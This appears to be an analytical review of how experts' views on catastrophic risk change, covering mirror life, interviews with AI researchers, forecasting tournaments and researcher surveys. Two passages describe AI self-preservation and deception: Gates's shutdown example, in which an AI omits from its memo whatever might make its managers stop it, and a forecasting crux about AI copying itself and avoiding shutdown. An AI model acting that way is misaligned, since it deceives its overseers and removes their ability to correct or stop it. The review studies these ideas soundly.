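Agreement spread quickly among specialists. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference in June, and further meetings were planned in Manchester and Singapore. In September the National Academies held a workshop that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had asked for.

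UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, then recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper to create and accessible to more people. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, said it would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Many of the scientists planned to meet in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss which experiments to rule out.

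Researchers seem to have changed what they work on, too. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise reports that no research group is known to be working on mirror organisms. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but may have done so before the warning. Stopping was easier because nobody was close to succeeding.

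The warning had less effect outside this circle. At a session on mirror life at the 2025 iGEM student competition, most of the audience had heard the term only briefly or not at all. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, asked scientists from several fields and got answers ranging from terror to "Not at all". Alexander Titus, a member of the US commission on biotechnology and national security, told Zadeh that such doomsday scenarios distract from measurable threats. Ellington ranked mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity.

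### What the three cases have in common

| | Drug-design software | Gene drives | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside prompt | A conference invitation | None known | A foundation's staff, then Esvelt |
| Concrete mechanism | The software listed known and possible poisons | Even weak drives would spread in the wild | Immune cells might not notice the bacteria |
| Role of colleagues | Conference hosts reviewed the work | Other modellers worked on the question with Esvelt | Specialists tried and failed to find a flaw |
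| Alternative work | The same software, with restricted access | Drives that stay local | Mirror molecules made without mirror bacteria |

Each of the scientists could name a specific way their own work might cause harm. General warnings had done much less to change researchers' beliefs. The 1992 letter stated the main danger of mirror life, but nobody then worked through the immunology and ecology behind the argument, and the biologists who might have cared had no reason to think it urgent.

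They could also all continue with something close to their old work. Berg could too when he held back his experiment in 1971, but the bird flu researchers could not. Zhu is in a similar position to the bird flu researchers, because the mirror ribosome is his main goal. The pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also has a more innocent explanation, because a good substitute makes any given risk harder to justify.

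Respected colleagues clearly mattered in the case of mirror life. Relman could reach leading scientists whom a foundation's staff might not have persuaded on their own, and those scientists could check the parts of the argument in their own fields. But people who trust one another can also repeat one another's mistakes. The organisers chose whom to consult, and some of their money came from a foundation already concerned about catastrophic risk. Knowing how many experts heard the full argument and declined to sign would help show how strong the apparent consensus is.

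The cases are also less independent than they appear in the table, since Esvelt was central to two of them. He had already turned against one use of his own invention, which may have made him unusually willing to suspect another technology.

### Exercises that changed nobody

These cases were recorded because the scientists changed their minds. A scientist who turns against a project makes a good story, as do the AI pioneers who have come to fear AI. A laboratory that spends an afternoon imagining the worst and finds nothing alarming has little reason to publish. If 100 laboratories did this and five changed course, a reader might hear only about the five and conclude that the exercise nearly always changes researchers' minds.

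In 2019, an NSF meeting brought ethicists together with the scientists who would do the work, and they discussed mirror bacteria for days without anyone becoming alarmed. This is the closest thing to a recorded failure to notice the danger, although the meeting was meant to find exciting projects and nobody was assigned to look for a catastrophe. Five years later, many of the same people had reversed their view. By then they had spoken to immunologists, someone had asked them to attack a specific claim, and the technology had advanced, so comparing the two occasions can't establish which of these changed their minds.

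A funder could test this properly by asking many research groups to examine the worst case for their own projects. A random half would do so alone, and the others with a specialist from a neighbouring field. Everyone would estimate the risk before the exercise, immediately afterwards and a year later. The funder would have to commit in advance to publishing every result, including those from groups that became less worried or did not change their minds.

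## Putting the arguments to AI researchers and forecasters

Several biologists came to fear mirror life after long conversations with specialists, but nobody recorded their estimates of the danger as their views changed. People worried about AI have also put their case directly to researchers and to sceptical forecasters, and some of them recorded such estimates.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and early March 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers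 intend.

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 of the conversations. They lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees had answered a cold email and were paid, which probably attracted some people who would never have gone to a talk on AI risk.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The misalignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, which is also dangerous. To illustrate the shutdown argument, Gates described an AI that runs a company and needs human approval for its plans, which its managers want in a one-page memo. The AI gets more done when they approve, so it leaves out whatever might make them stop it. A goal that it could not achieve if switched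 off is enough to make it do this, even without an instinct for survival.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the misalignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 did not. For the shutdown argument, the numbers were 55 and 36. These counts are biased towards agreement because the analysts counted anyone who ever accepted an argument as calling it valid, even if they also rejected it.

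Researchers who rejected the misalignment argument often said that developers would solve the problem as a normal part of their work, or that testing would catch failures before release. Some pointed out that people have misaligned goals too. The usual objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would give an AI such a goal and that people would supervise it. Seventeen researchers thought misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Many assumed that governments, companies or society were already dealing with the problem, much as the computer scientists interviewed in 2023 assumed that somebody else was checking for unintended consequences.

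Most of these objections are predictions about what developers and institutions will do. Evidence about how well testing and supervision work might answer them, but stating the argument more clearly would not.

Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to accept both arguments. This is some evidence against the idea that employers shape researchers' views, though the academics also had careers in AI to protect.

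### What "a lasting effect" could mean

In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers with follow-up questions, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Only four people did not reply, so nonresponse to the follow-up cannot have distorted these figures much.

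The researchers were not asked which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the misalignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect. The figure for the others works out at about 60%. Some of these others may have later accepted the argument, but some may have become surer that it was wrong or kept thinking about it. Of 19 people who had said during the interview that they had not changed their mind about anything, seven later reported a lasting effect.

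The answers are also self-reports, given to the person who conducted the interviews. In notes on the project, Gates suggests that a friendly relationship makes people more open to discussion, whatever the quality of the arguments. It may also make them reluctant to say that the conversation had no lasting effect. A "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to changing research topic, because respondents answered only yes or no.

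Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the researchers' views would have changed anyway. In April 2022, for example, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions, and some researchers may have rethought the pace of progress because of it. Gates could have selected twice as many researchers and interviewed a random half. The follow-up would then have had to ask both groups for their estimates of the risk, because people who had not been interviewed could not say whether an interview had affected them.

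Skipped questions inflate some of the other results. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. Gates added this question late and tended not to ask it when people seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind. If none of the 39 people without a recorded answer had changed their mind, the share would be 25%. Gates also seldom asked people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, so the share who were potentially interested (13 of 55) is inflated too.

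None of those 13 later reported a new action. All 12 people who did report one had either turned down alignment work or given no answer about it. This may be chance. Eleven of the 13 answered the follow-up, and if each had a 15% chance of reporting an action, there would be about a 17% chance (0.85¹¹) that none did. Still, counting expressions of interest after a talk may not identify the people who will act.

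### What researchers like to read

Gates also helped run the pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 randomly selected authors of machine-learning papers spent roughly three and a half hours on eight essays and talks. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

Participants most liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how engineers and philosophers think differently about AI risk. Engineers start from problems in existing systems, while philosophers are readier to reason about very advanced ones. Participants least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and many disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear.

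The ratings measured what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, which may differ from what would change their minds. One reader of the results pointed out that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, so a text could score well by challenging its readers less. Everyone also went through the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them, including the second favourite, a talk by Gates.

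### Does knowledge produce concern?

If researchers dismiss the risk because they don't know the arguments, teaching them should raise their concern. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. Gates's shutdown argument rests on "instrumental convergence", which 21% of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey knew well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, but the detailed results show that more had.) The experts least familiar with such terms were the least concerned.

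Another term in the survey was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Some of this gap comes from who was in the sample. Field recruited most of the survey's AI safety researchers through a fellowship programme on AI safety. They made up only 9% of respondents, but they knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the other respondents. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who agreed with the statement would be four people. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and all eight disagreed, then four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. The gap between 22% and 41% is still noticeable, but 18 people are too few to measure it well.

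The remaining gap need not mean that knowledge causes concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the basic argument weak have little reason to learn its technical terms. Field also found that people who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that the risks were overstated, while those who expected it to act as an agent tended to reject both claims. Someone's general picture of AI could therefore determine both what they read and how much they worry. The one part of the survey that could have shown cause and effect randomly assigned people texts to read, and it found no clear effect.

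Better-informed people were more worried in one sample, but the audience at Harvard in March 2026 showed a different pattern. Before a persuasive talk there, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard about AI risk and the probability they gave to catastrophe. Afterwards, those who had heard more gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), because newcomers had raised their estimates most and the only self-described experts who changed theirs had lowered them.

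Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been responding to the counterarguments. Kestin had asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier designs because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. But only two of the ten experts changed their views, which could easily be chance.

The newcomers' average rise of 12 percentage points is also less precise than it looks. Participants chose from seven bands, such as 20–40% and 40–60%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each, so someone whose estimate rose from 39% to 41% counted as moving 20 points. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up, and if each had moved by one 20-point band, the average rise would be 12 points. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the paper's two authors. They did not question the audience again later. Most of the audience did not do research for a living.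 Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, though others worked in scientific fields outside universities.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

A talk mostly presents one side of an argument, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, each side had a reason to persuade the other. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

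The superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In later stages, superforecasters and experts also argued with each other. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

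The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions that can be answered within a year or two. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. That gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but less reason to forecast accurately.

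These were the final median estimates for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear war, biological risks and AI, and the gap was widest for AI.

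The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely met the arguments about extinction from AI before, perhaps including some of the AI experts, who might have worked on something like robot arms. He doubted that a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, gave them enough time to absorb the arguments. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people could think recent progress in AI was mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

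Selection may also explain part of the difference between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement encourages people to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. Surveys that recruit experts this way may therefore overstate how worried experts in general are.

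Estimates this small also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When researchers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another. Forecasters are more used to working with small probabilities, but they too have little experience of forecasting extinction.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

To test whether more time and better discussion would help, the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

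The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so complete that it would last at least a million years.

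The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Participants debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became hostile. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise the other's reasoning.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
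|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell. Excluding one sceptic who corrected a typing mistake, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, and none raised theirs.

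The discussion may explain only part of the fall from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another now thought it somewhat more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. So the discussion may have changed the estimates of at most three concerned participants.

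Bayes' rule shows how far apart the groups were. To move from 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), a sceptic would need evidence that is 333 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. The sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, which corresponds to evidence 1.2 times as likely.

Lack of effort and misunderstanding are poor explanations for this. The typical sceptic spent two full working weeks on the project, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. But the way they chose participants made agreement less likely. A superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to give a forecast above 1% could not join as a sceptic, so the sceptics were people whom four months of argument had already failed to persuade.

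Scientists in other fields more often report that such projects changed their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could often run an experiment together to see when each person's theory held, while the participants in the AI project could only argue and forecast.

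### What would change their minds

The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. A good crux needs to have a reasonable chance of going either way and to make a real difference when it does. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's estimate:

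(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%

Otherwise the person would already have reason to change the estimate. Even with a crux this informative, the estimate will most likely move by less than five points.

One of the best cruxes the two groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. But the groups expected the answer to reduce the typical gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in most AI abilities and its economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

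The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The researchers in the reading study had also asked for evidence instead of philosophy. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, so an experiment that persuaded one side might not persuade the other.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they might also just follow the group. Either influence could keep a whole group's views from changing, because each member may be waiting for the others to change first.

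The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. They differed more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

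They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The possibility that people in remote places would survive explains only part of the gap. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

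Yet many sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

Readers disagreed about what the stalemate implied. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument. Another agreed, but replied that if a complicated argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably weak. The same reader added that superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake, whereas people in AI safety may feel very important because they believe they are right. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest giving the sceptics'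 resistance some weight without treating it as a refutation.

### Checking the forecasts

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. So neither group has a better short-term record to support its view of 2100.

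Both groups predicted at least one AI milestone far too late. Superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress should have raised it in response. Someone who doubted that advanced AI would aim to harm people had less reason to, because the result is evidence about AI's abilities, not its goals.

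A forecaster's accuracy over three years is also limited evidence of accuracy over the next 75. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill concerns political events no more than two years ahead.

A single tournament can't follow people as the evidence changes, so in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month until 2028, the institute asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public to make forecasts about AI and explain their reasons. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. Because the same people are asked each time, the institute can distinguish changes in individuals' views from changes in who belongs to the field, which it couldn't do by surveying a new sample each time. It could also compare forecasts made just before and just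 after an important event.

LEAP offers a rough test of whether employers shape forecasts. In the first three rounds, the institute compared every pair of expert groups on questions about the pace of AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. People in the industry apparently expected much the same future as economists and policy specialists. In toxicology, by contrast, industry scientists trusted evidence of cancer in animals less than academics did. But the toxicologists were judging harm, while LEAP's questions were mostly about progress. An employee who expects rapid progress may still play down its dangers. Also, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies.

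The panel's forecasts can also be misread. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop cures for cancer. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone 90% sure that 23% of the panel will choose it and someone 50% sure would both answer 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

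### Tailored dialogue with conspiracy believers

None of these attempts to persuade people about AI had both a control group and a follow-up. A 2024 trial on conspiracy theories, by Thomas Costello and colleagues, had both. More than 2,000 Americans told an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. For a random subset, the chatbot replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. The others talked to it about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

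The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that conspiracy believers were almost immune to evidence because they wanted to believe. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up study, tests whether the effect depended on the messenger, since people may see a chatbot as politically neutral. The dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, which makes it more likely that the facts, matched to each person's own reasons, caused much of the effect.

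The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration also lowered its median estimate by a fifth, from 25% to 20%. Without the participants' explanations, someone could have concluded that the debate had as large an effect as the chatbot. Costello and colleagues could rule out outside news as the cause of the chatbot's effect because their control group had lived through the same events.

The same method will probably change experts' minds less. When someone believes that a moon landing was faked, a chatbot can cite documents and physical evidence that the person may never have seen. AI researchers and forecasters disagree about the future, and neither side has a fact that would settle it. Experts have also usually heard the main arguments and can think of objections that a newcomer could not. At Harvard, the average rise was largest among people who had heard little about the subject. A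 researcher who changes position may also have to explain it to colleagues, whereas a conspiracy believer can change position in private.

The trial's organisers also knew which change in belief counted as an improvement. If a chatbot persuaded AI researchers to raise or lower their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, nobody could say whether their judgment had improved. Experimenters could still adapt the trial by giving each participant the best replies to their own reasons for worry or confidence, then scoring everyone, including a control group, on their forecasts of safety test results over the following year.

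## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2026

All AI researchers have watched AI improve. If direct experience changes how they judge risk, their survey answers should have shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The research organisation AI Impacts had asked researchers about AI's long-term effects in 2016 and in the summer of 2022, and it repeated most of its questions in October 2023.

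### Earlier dates, the same risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two of these surveys and compares them with the first. The 2022 survey was sent to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) took part. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher.

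In one question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
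| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. The estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome did not shift in the same way. Support for safety research grew, but nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT. However, researchers were asked how much priority safety research should have compared with its current level. Governments and companies were paying more attention to safety by late 2023, so researchers who gave the same answer as before may have been asking for more.

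A general impression of rapid progress may explain much of the 13-year shift. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. But respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left less room for a large shift.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

A researcher could expect the machines sooner and still have no reason to change the 5%, because the question about outcomes takes their arrival for granted. The danger within a fixed period would grow all the same. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if the machines arrive, and raises the chance that they arrive by 2047 from 40% to 50%. The chance that they arrive by then and turn out extremely badly rises from

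40% × 5% = 2%  to  50% × 5% = 2.5%

but the answer on the questionnaire is still 5%. Researchers who thought that safety work needed those 13 years should have raised the 5% as well, and there is no sign in the median that many did.

Rounding makes the median hard to move. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, another 20% put it at least at 5% but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The middle respondent falls in the second group, where most people presumably wrote exactly 5%, so the median would probably not have risen until about half the sample answered above 5%.

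One random group of the survey's respondents gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of the group answered 10% or more. A second group gave the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, and 51% answered 10% or more. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. The four-point difference in the share answering 10% or more could be due to chance, but it was enough to double the median.

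Means are more sensitive than medians, but a minority with very high estimates can dominate them. For the first group's question, Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that rapid progress frightens researchers.

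A change in who answered could also explain the fall. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 participants answered the question about outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the share of participants giving at least 10% that year would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but unworried people may well have been more likely to give up on the 2022 survey. The four extra venues are a weaker explanation, because authors from the original two had views very similar to those of the full sample in 2023.

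The way questions were framed had a large effect on the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date in the 2023 survey was 2116 instead of 2047. People who named a year for a given probability expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34. Both versions were used in both rounds, so framing cannot easily explain the change between rounds. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. But people whose answers depend so much on wording probably do not hold firm beliefs about dates, and a 5% answer about extinction may be no firmer. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

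### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 58% of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted could be as low as about 9% if none of the researchers who didn't take part would have given that answer.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives good reasons to think the truth is far from that. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI cannot have produced that figure alone.

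Critics disagree about the direction of any remaining bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, leaned towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Some known biases pull in opposite directions. Women and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were both less likely to reply, but women expected less extreme outcomes, while people with first degrees from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

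Researchers might also write 5% when they mean a far smaller probability, as members of the public apparently did when asked about extinction. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and none seem to have appeared since. The published series therefore stops in October 2023, well before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody can use it to find out whether the much faster progress of 2025 and 2026 changed researchers' beliefs about risk, even though ChatGPT had not.

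### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers about their attitudes. They objected to asking for probabilities because they thought it treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Their analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, a much smaller share than in the AI Impacts surveys. These respondents were unpaid and more varied than those in the AI Impacts surveys, and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

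Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The gap resembles the one between toxicologists and the public and has the same possible causes.

The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common replies concerned deliberate harm by criminals and others (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk. Both were less common than worries about the public misunderstanding AI (5.4%) and about hype (5.1%).

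Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the result, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that conclusion, because each person could name only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance but thinks AI is already spreading false news before elections could sensibly name the false news. Some who named deliberate harm may also have been thinking of a catastrophe, such as an engineered virus.

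The two surveys agree fairly well. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% did. The UCL survey measured which risk each person prioritized, whereas the 5% median is an estimate of probability. Researchers can rank extinction low among their daily worries and still give it a probability that most people would find alarming.

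A third wording produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They judged that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. The higher numbers are therefore not evidence that fear has grown since the 2023 result of 5%.

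The UCL survey took place only once, so it cannot show a change either, but it hints at the effect of expecting progress. Tech Brew (2025) reports that respondents who believed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Perhaps enthusiasm for AI leads people to expect both rapid progress and good results. If so, researchers who became convinced by ChatGPT that powerful AI was coming might have become more hopeful, which would fit the lower mean in 2023.

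### Interviews about automating AI research

Researchers may react more strongly to progress that affects their own work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Participants most often worried that this would concentrate power in a few hands and speed up progress out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use.

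The share of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, recommendations, and contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who dismiss the idea of self-improving AI rarely write papers about it, though a few of the papers' authors were critics.

The interviews are more useful for comparing people who had all thought about the subject. Seven participants worked for leading AI companies, four had done so in the past and nine were academics. The academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company staff took this source of danger more seriously, even though motivated reasoning might lead them to play down risks that their employers are creating.

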